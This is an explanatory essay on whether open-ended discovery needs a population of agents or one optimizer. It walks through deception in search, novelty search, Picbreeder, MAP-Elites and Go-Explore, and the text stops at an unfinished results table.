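# Does open-ended discovery need a diverse population of agents, or can one optimizer do it?

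## What does it mean to set one optimizer against a population?

Open-ended discovery is a process that keeps producing things that are new and learnable to an observer, with no final goal fixed in advance. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human science and technology are others. The idea became popular in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, and AI researchers now apply it to systems they hope will keep inventing indefinitely.

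An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest on a given objective. It can stall on a mediocre result if every small change from there lowers the score. Many researchers conclude that discovery needs a diverse population, meaning many searchers that differ enough for some to go where others would not. Sceptics reply that one well-designed searcher can hold all the variety it needs. But "population" and "diverse" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

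### The vocabulary of search

In the search for a drug, the *search space* is the set of all candidate molecules. *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (Gummesson Svensson, Tyrchan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of up to 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. Chemists have made and tested only millions, according to the review *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence*. The *objective* is the score a searcher uses to compare candidates, such as how strongly a molecule is predicted to bind to a protein involved in a disease.

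*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defines a search algorithm as a rule that takes every point tried so far, with its score, and returns a new point to try. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defines an optimizer in almost the same way. Neither definition limits how the rule works internally.

A *local optimum* is a candidate that is better than all its neighbours but worse than some candidate further away. Suppose a chemist changes a molecule one atom at a time and keeps each change that improves binding. Eventually no single change helps and the chemist stops, possibly far from the best molecule. The available moves determine which molecules are neighbours, so a chemist who could swap whole rings of atoms would stop in different places. Similarly, *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) points out that the best plan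 an AI agent finds is only the best of those its tools and memory let it reach.

Searchers also have to divide their effort between exploration and exploitation. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes *exploration* as the pursuit of new possibilities and *exploitation* as the use of old certainties. The returns to exploration are "uncertain, distant, and often negative" (March, quoted in Managing Research Library's *exploration* entry). An organization that only explores pays for its experiments without collecting the benefits, while one that only exploits keeps refining the molecule it already has.

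*A bottom-up approach to find lead compounds in expansive chemical spaces* (Serrano-Morrás, Bertran-Mostazo and colleagues, 2025) describes a drug search with separate phases for exploration and exploitation. The target was BRD4, a protein with a role in cell growth. In the exploration phase, software tested about four million small molecular fragments against a model of the protein, sorted those that fit it into 2,000 groups, and narrowed these down to five fragments. In the exploitation phase, it searched a commercial catalogue for larger molecules built around each fragment, taking up to 20 million per fragment, and ranked the results. The team also ran the second phase from fragments and drugs that chemists already knew. Across all the runs, they selected 102 molecules. A supplier was able to make 85, and 25 of those passed both initial laboratory screens for binding. A single pipeline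 with a single aim carried out both phases, so a search can need exploration without needing many searchers.

Here, an *agent* is a searcher that has its own memory and makes its own choices. A *population of agents* is several of them, which may or may not share a model or a goal. Optimization textbooks instead use "population" to mean a set of candidate solutions. *Essentials of Metaheuristics* (Luke, 2009) divides search methods into single-state methods, which work on one candidate at a time, and population methods, which hold many at once. The best-known population method, the genetic algorithm, copies good candidates with small random changes and mixes parts of one with parts of another. A textbook summary from Manning gives the standard argument for population methods, which is that many candidates cover the space in parallel and are less likely to end in a poor local optimum, though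 they need more computation.

But holding many candidates does not guarantee that they differ. *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* compared molecule-designing programs by how many distinct promising molecules each found. Genetic algorithms did poorly, although they compete well when the task is to find one good molecule. The suggested explanation is that they make small edits to molecules they already hold, so they are slow to reach molecules that differ much from a hit.

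A more basic difficulty is how to count optimizers. A genetic algorithm with a thousand candidates is one optimizer under the mathematical definition above, since it takes the record of past trials and returns the next thing to try. A thousand chemists who pooled every result and followed an agreed plan would also be one optimizer. Anything a population adds must therefore come from how the searchers differ and what information they don't share.

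### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition precise enough to test. They call a system open-ended for a given observer exactly when the things it turns out, taken in order, are both novel and learnable to that observer. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing only the first t products, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

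- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, some later product will always be harder to predict, but further study makes each upcoming product easier to predict.

A television showing static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that no frame is more surprising than the last. If someone keeps switching the set to new, unrelated channels, each switch is surprising, but the sequence isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) applies the same idea by rewarding an AI system according to how much a second model's error on the system's output falls as that model learns from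 it. Pure noise gets no reward, although it ranks highest on Shannon's measure of information.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien understands them perfectly and finds nothing new. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stays open-ended to a human observer for roughly a month of training, and then the novelty levels off. The observer's measure of error also determines what is interesting. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and studies the method. Two observers who care about different features can therefore disagree about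 the same system without either being wrong.

These conditions don't require a population. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended for human experts because it kept producing strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, with winning as its only objective. That fixed goal keeps it short of open-ended discovery in the full sense, but it is still one system that meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues also say a system can be its own observer, as when a person has a series of insights that each build on the last.

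Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead. Their measure, the bit-equivalent of a reward, is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. An environment with a fixed set of N actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying the best action takes at most log N units of information, and learning more does not increase the reward.

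Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds or subtracts a fixed, unknown amount of reward, and most subtract. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches, and there are always more good ones to find. Zhu and Van Roy prove that one agent, running a modified version of a standard algorithm, keeps learning at the required rate. So a single agent is enough under this definition too, at least in this example. But the example is an easy one. The switches do not interact, so turning on a good switch never rules out a better combination, and the agent cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The argument for populations is about problems with *deception*, where steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution.

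### Five places where diversity can lie

Since the number of searchers settles so little, it helps to ask what differs from what. Diversity can lie in:

1. the solutions kept, when a searcher stores candidates because they are unlike one another;
2. the lines of search, when several searches run with separate memories, so that a wrong turn in one does not mislead the rest;
3. the models or minds, when searchers differ in training, knowledge or habits of thought;
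4. the goals, when searchers pursue different objectives or answer to different judges of worth;
5. the owners, when independent parties control the searchers and none can overrule the others.

A system can have some of these kinds of diversity without the others. Suppose a drug company runs a thousand copies of one language model, gives each copy its own lead and its own notes, and keeps the best molecule from every lead. Its solutions and lines of search are varied, but all the copies may share a blind spot because they are the same model. The company also has one goal, since the same test ranks every molecule, and one owner, who can end the whole project. If five rival firms rented that same model, looked for drugs against the same protein, and ranked them with the same test, they would have independent owners but might get nearly identical results.

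The drug-design work of Gummesson Svensson and colleagues is a real example of variety in the solutions without variety in the agents. Their program writes a molecule as a string of symbols, a scoring model rates the finished molecule between 0 and 1, and training makes high-scoring strings more likely. Left unchecked, such a program settles on one family of similar molecules. A common remedy is to add a memory that counts how many promising molecules the program has already produced with each scaffold, the core that remains when a molecule's side chains are removed. Once the count for a scaffold reaches a limit (25, say), further promising molecules with that scaffold score zero. There is still one agent and one model, but past successes now push the search toward other scaffolds.

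The team wanted varied molecules because scoring models learn from limited data, and the top-rated molecule may therefore be useless or unsafe in the body. Variety helps protect against a wrong objective and also helps a search escape a local optimum, and these two benefits are easy to confuse.

### One power or several

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton may still contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

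In a *multipolar scenario*, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry describes it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Scholars of international relations use "multipolar" only for more than two centres of power, but according to an EA Forum entry (2021), some writers use it for any world with more than one.

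A need for diversity is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a multipolar world. A singleton could keep varied solutions, run separate lines of search, build different models with different goals, and even permit rival firms. The only thing it could not contain is an owner whom nobody can overrule. Which outcome is more likely also depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and much of the debate about takeoff has little to do with search.

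### What would count as evidence

The claim that discovery needs a population of agents, and doesn't just benefit from one, would gain support if several agents with separate memories regularly found things that one agent missed, even when the one agent kept a good archive, meaning a store of varied past solutions that it could start from again. The two sides would have to be compared at *matched compute*, with the same budget in tokens, evaluations, money or time, and the gap would have to persist as the budget grew. Removing one kind of difference at a time would make the comparison better still. For example, if the advantage disappeared when a mixture of models was replaced with copies of the best one, that would show that the benefit came from using different models.

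The claim that open-ended discovery needs a diverse population would lose support if a single agent with an archive, or with a penalty on repeating itself, matched the population using the same resources. It would also lose support if the population's lead disappeared once the single agent had as many attempts. Beating a searcher that only climbs to the nearest local optimum proves very little, because hardly anyone argues that such a searcher is enough. The record of human science is also ambiguous, because scientists differ in memory, training, goals and employers all at once, and we can't tell which difference explains their success.

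The claim about independent owners requires even stronger evidence. The evidence would have to show discoveries that one owner would have missed even if it could use as many models and goals as it liked, perhaps because it shut down a line of work that looked worthless and nobody else could continue it.

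## Why can a search that follows a single goal get stuck?

A search that follows a single goal can get stuck because the steps that lead to the goal don't always look like progress. This problem is called deception. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it stops to the exit. One corridor runs almost up to the exit but ends at a wall. Another reaches the exit but first leads away from it. Robots that drive into the dead end score better than robots that make only the first turns of the real route. If the search breeds new robots only from the high scorers, nearly all the robots will soon end up in the dead end.

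The first turns of the real route are *stepping stones*, discoveries that score low on the current objective but make a later, valuable discovery reachable.

### Searching for novelty instead

Lehman and Stanley simulated two such mazes in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four for the direction of the exit. A neural network turned the readings into movements, and the robot had 400 time steps to get out. They searched for good networks with NEAT, a genetic algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over time. The objective was f = b − d, where d is the distance from the robot's final position to the exit and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

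They then ran the same algorithm with a different score. *Novelty search* ignores the exit and scores each robot by how much its behaviour differs from what other robots have done. It works like this:

1. Run a robot and record its behaviour, which in the maze means only the place where it stopped.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
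3. Calculate the sparseness, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the robot's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbours, and dist is the distance between two behaviours.
4. If ρ is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive. The program raises the threshold when the archive grows quickly and lowers it when the archive stops growing.
5. Breed new robots from those with the highest ρ, and repeat.

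Suppose a hundred robots have already stopped in the dead end. The next one to stop there has fifteen neighbours within a unit or two, so its ρ is tiny, however close it is to the exit. A robot that turned away and stopped in an empty corridor might have a ρ of 40, and the search would continue from there. The program still checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only so that it can end the search.

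Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

| Score | Easier maze: runs solved | Easier maze: average robots tested | Harder maze: runs solved | Harder maze: average robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (solved runs) |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
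| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the harder maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the exit was no better than scoring them at random.

The method that failed already had a population of 250 networks. NEAT protects unusual networks by making each compete mainly with others of similar structure. That kept the wiring varied, but robots with very different wiring can still all drive into the same dead end. Novelty search used the same population and protection, and it succeeded because its score and archive made the robots behave differently from one another.

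Novelty search can also be described as one optimizer, since it always breeds from whatever has the highest novelty score, ρ. Lehman and Stanley (2011) reject this description in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, arguing that an objective marks out a region of the search space to aim for, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been. That difference is real, but a single program with a single scoring rule still avoided getting stuck. To do so, it needed a memory of its past behaviour but no independent agents.

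The 2011 chapter also reports a walking test in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could. The robot could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Walking is deceptive because an early robot can gain distance by falling forward, and getting better at falling does not lead to walking. Novelty search compared robots by their positions at one-second intervals, so a new way of falling counted as novel only until the archive held others like it. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and those from the distance objective 2.88 metres. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Results also varied more between novelty search runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

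### When most novelty is worthless

These results date from 2008 and 2011, and the researchers had chosen the two mazes because they were deceptive. To get a broader sample, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 steps. They evolved small computer programs to steer the robot and ran each method ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search did, and it gained more from extra generations. But every method got worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved mazes with routes of more than about 80 steps.

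Novelty search also depends on the maze having walls around it. A closed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the objective-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Lehman and Stanley argue that a large space is not a problem in itself, because novelty search still worked when they described each robot by 400 numbers that traced its whole path. They accept that large parts of some spaces are uninteresting, and they suggest restricting which behaviours count as novel.

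That restriction has to come from someone who knows which differences matter. The original experiment gave the search a hint of this kind, because the exit is a place and the researchers described each robot by where it stopped. When they described robots by their distance from the exit instead, all robots at the same distance looked alike, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) explains that it is hard to write down a measure of what is interesting, because many ways of being different never lead to a stepping stone.

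One remedy is to bring the objective back as part of the score. The 2008 paper proposed using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them, because novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, describes an experiment by Cuccu and Gomez (2011) that blended the two scores and worked best when novelty made up between 40% and 90% of the blend. *Evolutionary Policy Transfer and Search Methods for Boosting Behavior Quality* (2017) compared search methods on keep-away, a task in which a team of simulated football robots tries to keep the ball. A hybrid of novelty and the objective did best when it started from behaviour evolved on an easier version of the task. Later methods such as MAP-Elites combine the two by design.

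*Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task* (Riley, 2015), a student project, varied how much a walking robot could gain by falling over. Objective-based search beat novelty search at every setting, with average best scores between 0.56 and 0.73 against 0.19. But novelty search got only a tenth of the trials, because it had a population of 10 instead of 100 and both methods ran for 15 generations. The walker was also a simplified figure in a world without gravity, and Riley suggests that the task may not have been very deceptive. The result is therefore weak evidence about novelty search in general.

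### The pictures that nobody could breed twice

People may be able to judge which novelties are interesting even if a formula can't. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and returned its brightness. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish the results, and anyone could continue from a published picture. Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment* (2014), counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures, including faces, butterflies and cars.

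The site as a whole had no goal, and visitors who wanted a particular picture were often frustrated. Stanley bred a car by accident while working from an alien's face, and this inspired novelty search, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018).

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the lack of a goal mattered. They took six pictures that visitors had bred and set each one as a target for the algorithm that had produced it. A computer, instead of a visitor, scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target. The population was 150 instead of 15, and each of the 20 runs per target could last 30,000 generations.

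| Target | Generations in the original discovery | Runs that reached the target | Average generations when reached | Network connections: original / re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 / – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 / – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 / – |

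Visitors had reached the Skull in about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15), whereas each failed run evaluated 4.5 million. The Skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program that selected pictures for their resemblance to a skull would have discarded all of them.

Comparing pixels may be a crude way to judge likeness, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure would do even worse, because it would give the doughnut an even lower score. They also checked that pixel comparison could guide a search at all. When they supplied the correct wiring for the Simple picture and let the program adjust only the five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

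A more serious objection is that Woolley and Stanley chose targets that Picbreeder had already produced. It produced the Skull once, and nothing suggests that its visitors would produce it again. If someone picks a winning lottery ticket and asks a second player to draw the same number, the second player's failure proves nothing about how to play. Woolley and Stanley reply that what matters is that Picbreeder keeps producing interesting pictures, whichever ones they are. "Once, after all, is enough for nature," they write. This is a good defence of Picbreeder as a source of discoveries, but in making it they concede that the experiment didn't compare two ways of reaching a chosen target, since the visitors weren't trying to reach one.

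A different kind of search later reached the target. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the Skull almost perfectly using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. Gradient descent failed on the evolved network's original wiring and worked only after they rearranged the network into regular layers. The earlier failures therefore came from combining a target with a particular set of moves, not from the target alone.

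But gradient descent had the finished picture to copy, which nobody has when looking for something unknown. The copy was also less useful as a stepping stone. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but the picture was still a skull. In the trained network, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other pictures. They suggest that large AI models may have the same weakness, but there is much less evidence for this hypothesis than for the findings about the pictures.

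Another open question is whether Picbreeder needed so many different people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the pictures. Each version of the experiment had 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times. On a measure of how much the published pictures varied in appearance, the human archive scored 0.681. The AI model scored 0.614 and published dozens of near-copies. Giving it ten written personalities didn't help (0.605), because each kept to one kind of picture. One personality, told to look for the colour of terracotta, published a long series of almost identical reddish squares.

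With 1,000 personalities the score rose to 0.665. Every personality used the same model, so giving a single model varied tastes was enough to raise the score. Replacing a quarter of the plain model's selections with random ones raised it about half as much, to 0.638. However, between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the many-personality archives were noisy patterns that depicted nothing, so some of the extra spread may be the kind of worthless novelty that made novelty search fail in the open maze.

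### The argument against objectives

Stanley and Lehman turned these findings into a general argument, best known from their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Lehman and Stanley had already set out its main steps in the 2011 chapter:

1. An ambitious goal is many steps away, so a search has to find the stepping stones first.
2. The stepping stones usually don't resemble the goal.
3. An objective scores candidates by how close they seem to the goal, so it gives the stepping stones low scores. The more ambitious the goal, the worse this gets.
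4. A search that pursues an ambitious goal directly will therefore usually end in a dead end.
5. Natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology have no single final goal, and they keep producing remarkable things. A search that collects interesting finds can therefore go further than one that pursues a goal, though nobody can choose in advance where it will arrive.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In support of the second, Lehman and Stanley point out that humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, and Stanley goes further and says that stepping stones almost never resemble the final product. Picbreeder's family trees support this claim for pictures. It is less clear how often it holds elsewhere, because examples like the flatworm are easy to collect and nobody picked them at random.

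The third premise is the weakest, because an objective doesn't have to measure resemblance to the goal. A planner who understands the problem can value a step for where it leads. The foundations of a bridge look nothing like a bridge, but an engineer starts with them because she knows what they make possible. Lehman and Stanley discuss a version of this reply, in which researchers train a system on a series of easier goals, and answer that for an ambitious goal it may be impossible to work out the right series beforehand. That seems correct where nobody knows what a given step will make possible, but it is much less convincing where people have a good theory of the subject. Most projects are a mixture of the two.

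The fourth step also uses the word "deceptive" too loosely. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time, and then say this means that the objective leads to local optima. But a search can also fail because the objective gives no information at all, or because the space is too big. If every hard problem counts as deceptive by definition, "ambitious goals are deceptive" means only that ambitious goals are hard. The harder of the two original mazes is better evidence, because the objective clearly led the robots into dead ends there.

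The evidence for the fifth premise suffers from survivorship bias, because we remember the accidents that led to discoveries and forget the aimless work that didn't. We also have only one example of life on a planet to learn from. Computer simulations provide more examples, but their results are less encouraging. Lehman and Stanley describe artificial worlds such as Tierra and Geb, in which digital creatures have no objective except to survive and reproduce. Even the worlds that pass formal tests of open-endedness have not come close to the variety or complexity of nature. According to the 2011 chapter, novelty search also "pales in comparison" to natural evolution. Removing the goal is therefore not enough to produce open-ended discovery.

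The human examples also involve goals. Lehman and Stanley describe art and technology as driven by many conflicting individual aims, and a Picbreeder visitor could spend an evening trying to breed a better butterfly. But the participants don't all share one goal, and old results remain available for others to build on. This is an argument for variety in the goals and in the solutions kept. It doesn't settle whether that variety has to come from separate agents.

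The other half of the survivorship objection is that some successes were planned. The Apollo programme set out to put people on the Moon and did so within a decade. Lehman and Stanley allow for such cases by saying that a search can be steered towards a "specific yet not-too-ambitious objective". On that view, the Moon landing was within reach by 1961 because earlier work on rockets and guidance, much of it done for other reasons, had supplied the stepping stones. This may well be right, but if a goal counts as modest whenever somebody reaches it, no planned success could count against the argument. To test the argument fairly, researchers would need to rate many goals for ambition before anyone pursued them, then compare how often people reached the ambitious ones by aiming at them with how often they reached them by accident.

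## Can one searcher avoid the trap by keeping many different solutions?

*Quality-diversity* methods combine the variety of novelty search with an objective by making solutions compete only with others of the same kind. They keep the best solution found for each of many kinds, so a clumsy two-legged robot can stay in the archive even if a six-legged one runs faster. If that is enough to overcome deception, one program with a well-organized archive can do much of what people want a population of agents for.

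### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the method that most later work builds on. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still calls it the canonical quality-diversity algorithm. It works like this:

1. Choose a score and a few *descriptors*, which are measurable features of a solution other than its score. If the score is a robot's speed, the descriptors could be its height and weight.
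2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Together these make a grid of cells, such as "tall and light".
3. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of the solution in it.
5. Measure the copy's score and descriptors to find out which cell it belongs in.
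6. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If it is full, replace the occupant only if the copy scores higher.
7. Go back to step 4 until the budget runs out.

Every filled cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent, however low its score. A slow robot with an unusual shape can therefore keep producing offspring, and one of them may be a fast robot with another shape.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and the right side. The descriptors were a network's total connection cost and how clearly it split into modules. They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, an earlier quality-diversity method and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for the score, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites produced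 the most varied set of networks and also the best single network. These results were preliminary, and the ordinary algorithm was a weak baseline because it had no mechanism for preserving variety.

The family trees of the winning networks are more informative. Most networks had a parent in a nearby cell, but over many generations the lines of descent passed through distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment by Nguyen and others, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for each cell did. The benefit there came from exchanging solutions between searches for different things, so many isolated searchers would have missed it.

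### A trap small enough to calculate

We can see exactly what the archive contributes in a puzzle with strings of 20 bits. The string of all ones scores 20. Any other string scores 19 minus its number of ones, so the string of all zeros scores 19, and a string with one zero scores 0.

Steepest ascent flips whichever bit raises the score most and stops when no flip raises it. From any string with 18 ones or fewer, every improvement removes a one, so the search ends at all zeros. It succeeds only if it starts at all ones or at one of the 20 strings with 19 ones. That is 21 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible starts, or about 1 in 50,000.

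Now the program gets an archive with 21 cells, one for each possible number of ones, and starts at all zeros, the bottom of the trap. On each trial it picks a filled cell at random, with equal chances, and flips one random bit of the string there. Once it has filled the cells for 0 to k ones, filling the next cell requires two things in the same trial. It has to pick the cell with k ones, with probability 1/(k + 1), and then flip one of that string's 20 − k zeros, with probability (20 − k)/20. This takes 20(k + 1)/(20 − k) trials on average.

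The total is the sum of these averages for k = 0 to 19. If j = 20 − k is the number of zeros left, each term becomes 20(21 − j)/j = 420/j − 20, and the sum is

420 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) − 20 × 20 = 420 × H₂₀ − 400 ≈ 420 × 3.5977 − 400 ≈ 1,111.

H₂₀ is the usual name for the sum in brackets. The first step takes one trial. On average, the step from 10 ones to 11 takes 22 trials, and the last step takes 400. Guessing strings at random would take about a million trials.

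The score contributes to this success only at the end, when it is used to recognize the answer. Apart from the answer, all strings with the same number of ones score the same, so the archive spreads from one cell to the next without ever finding a better string for a cell it has already filled.

That spreading slows the search when there is no trap. If the score were the number of ones, a program that held one string, flipped one random bit at a time and kept the improvements would get from all zeros to all ones in about 72 trials (20 × H₂₀). The archive would still need 1,111, because it would fill the same cells in the same order. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved the general version for a mutation that can flip several bits at once. With n bits, an archive with one cell per count of ones solves any problem whose score depends only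 on that count, including traps like this one, in a time that grows no faster than n² log n. A version with a single cell needs only about n log n on the easy problem.

Keeping 21 strings without cells would not have the same effect. In an ordinary population, a new string replaces the worst member if it scores higher, so the population soon consists of the all-zeros string and strings close to it. *SPEA2+* (2026) describes a similar failure on a problem with two best answers at opposite ends of the search space. A small population with no rule against duplicates needs exponential time to find both, because copies of the first one found crowd out everything else.

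Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that such a gap can also appear on practical problems. They let MAP-Elites and an ordinary population store up to the same number of solutions and use the same mutations, so the methods differed only in which solutions competed. One problem was set cover, where the task is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that contains all m items. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of about ln m + 1 of the minimum weight in polynomial time. On some instances, the ordinary population needs exponential time on average to get within a factor of 2ᵐ⁺¹/m. With 20 items, those factors are about 4 and 105,000.

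However, a standard greedy algorithm gives the same guarantee as MAP-Elites. It holds one partial collection and repeatedly adds the set that covers the most new items per unit of cost. The proof therefore shows that an archive can beat a population with no diversity rule, but not whether it can beat a single searcher using a method suited to the problem.

### The descriptor carries the result

Suppose the archive sorts the 20-bit strings only by their first bit. It now has two cells and again starts with all zeros. Flipping the first bit gives a one followed by 19 zeros, which goes in the second cell. After that, flipping any other bit produces a string that scores lower than the one already in its cell, so the program discards it. The archive holds the same two strings forever, and neither is close to the answer. Allowing several bits to flip at once barely helps. If each bit flips with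 a probability of 1/20, the chance of turning the second string into the answer in one trial is about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴.

Cell size matters too. If each cell covers three counts of ones instead of one, the all-zeros string shares a cell with the strings that have one or two ones, and scores higher than they do. Flipping one bit at a time can then never get the search out of that cell. Bossek and Sudholt show that with mutations that flip several bits, the time to fill all the cells grows exponentially with cell width, even on the easy problem.

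Counting ones worked because the answer happens to be the string with the most ones, so the descriptor revealed the answer. Fair tests usually hide the best string by swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at unknown positions, as *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) describes. Suppose the hidden answer has ten ones, and every other string scores 19 minus the number of places where it matches the answer. The bottom of the trap is now the answer with every bit flipped, which also has ten ones, so the two strings belong in the same cell. An archive that starts from the flipped string and changes one bit at a time never finds the answer, because no string it keeps matches the answer in more than ten places. Bossek and Sudholt likewise note that their proof fails if someone re-encodes the bits.

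The score itself is one descriptor that still works when the puzzle is disguised. An archive that keeps one string for each possible score needs 1,111 trials on average to find the answer, wherever it is hidden, because the score in this puzzle shows exactly how many bits match. Scores in real problems are rarely this informative. In the maze from the previous section, for example, we can't tell from a robot's distance to the exit which corridor it is in.

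Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, found the same dependence in large mazes with several dead ends. Some methods sorted robots by where they stopped, and others by the direction they mostly faced during each fifth of the run. On the two hardest mazes, with 20 runs of a million evaluations each, every method that used only the direction did worse than a plain search for robots that stopped near the exit, and only one of them ever reached an exit in the harder maze. Every method that used the stopping place, alone or with the direction, did better than the plain search.

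A varied archive can be misleading. On an easier maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 direction cells in 3 of 20 runs, but many of those cells held robots that never got out of the first trap. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor *aligned* when finding new values of it tends to lead to higher scores. They suggest combining an aligned descriptor, which gets the search past the traps, with one that captures the variety the user wants.

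A single searcher that keeps diverse solutions can therefore replace a population of agents only if there is a way to tell which differences to keep. Novelty search also needed a limit on which differences counted when the maze had no outer walls.

### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Earlier game-playing programs got bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations but still got stuck. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) proposed two explanations in *Go-Explore*. In *detachment*, a program explores part of one area, switches to another, and forgets how to get back to where it left off in the first. It has already used up the bonuses along the way, so no reward leads it back. In *derailment*, a program tries to return to a promising place, but its random exploratory moves knock it off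 course before it arrives.

Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of game states. It picks a stored state, restores it exactly, makes random moves from there and stores any state in a new cell, along with the moves that led to it. If it finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old route. A second phase trains a neural network on the best routes so that the network can play when the game includes random disturbances.

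The program can group states in two ways. One version shrinks the screen to a tiny grey picture and treats states as the same if their pictures match. The other uses knowledge of the game, such as the player's position, room, level and keys held. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) improved both versions.

| Player | Average score, 2019 version | Average score, 2020 version |
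|---|---|---|
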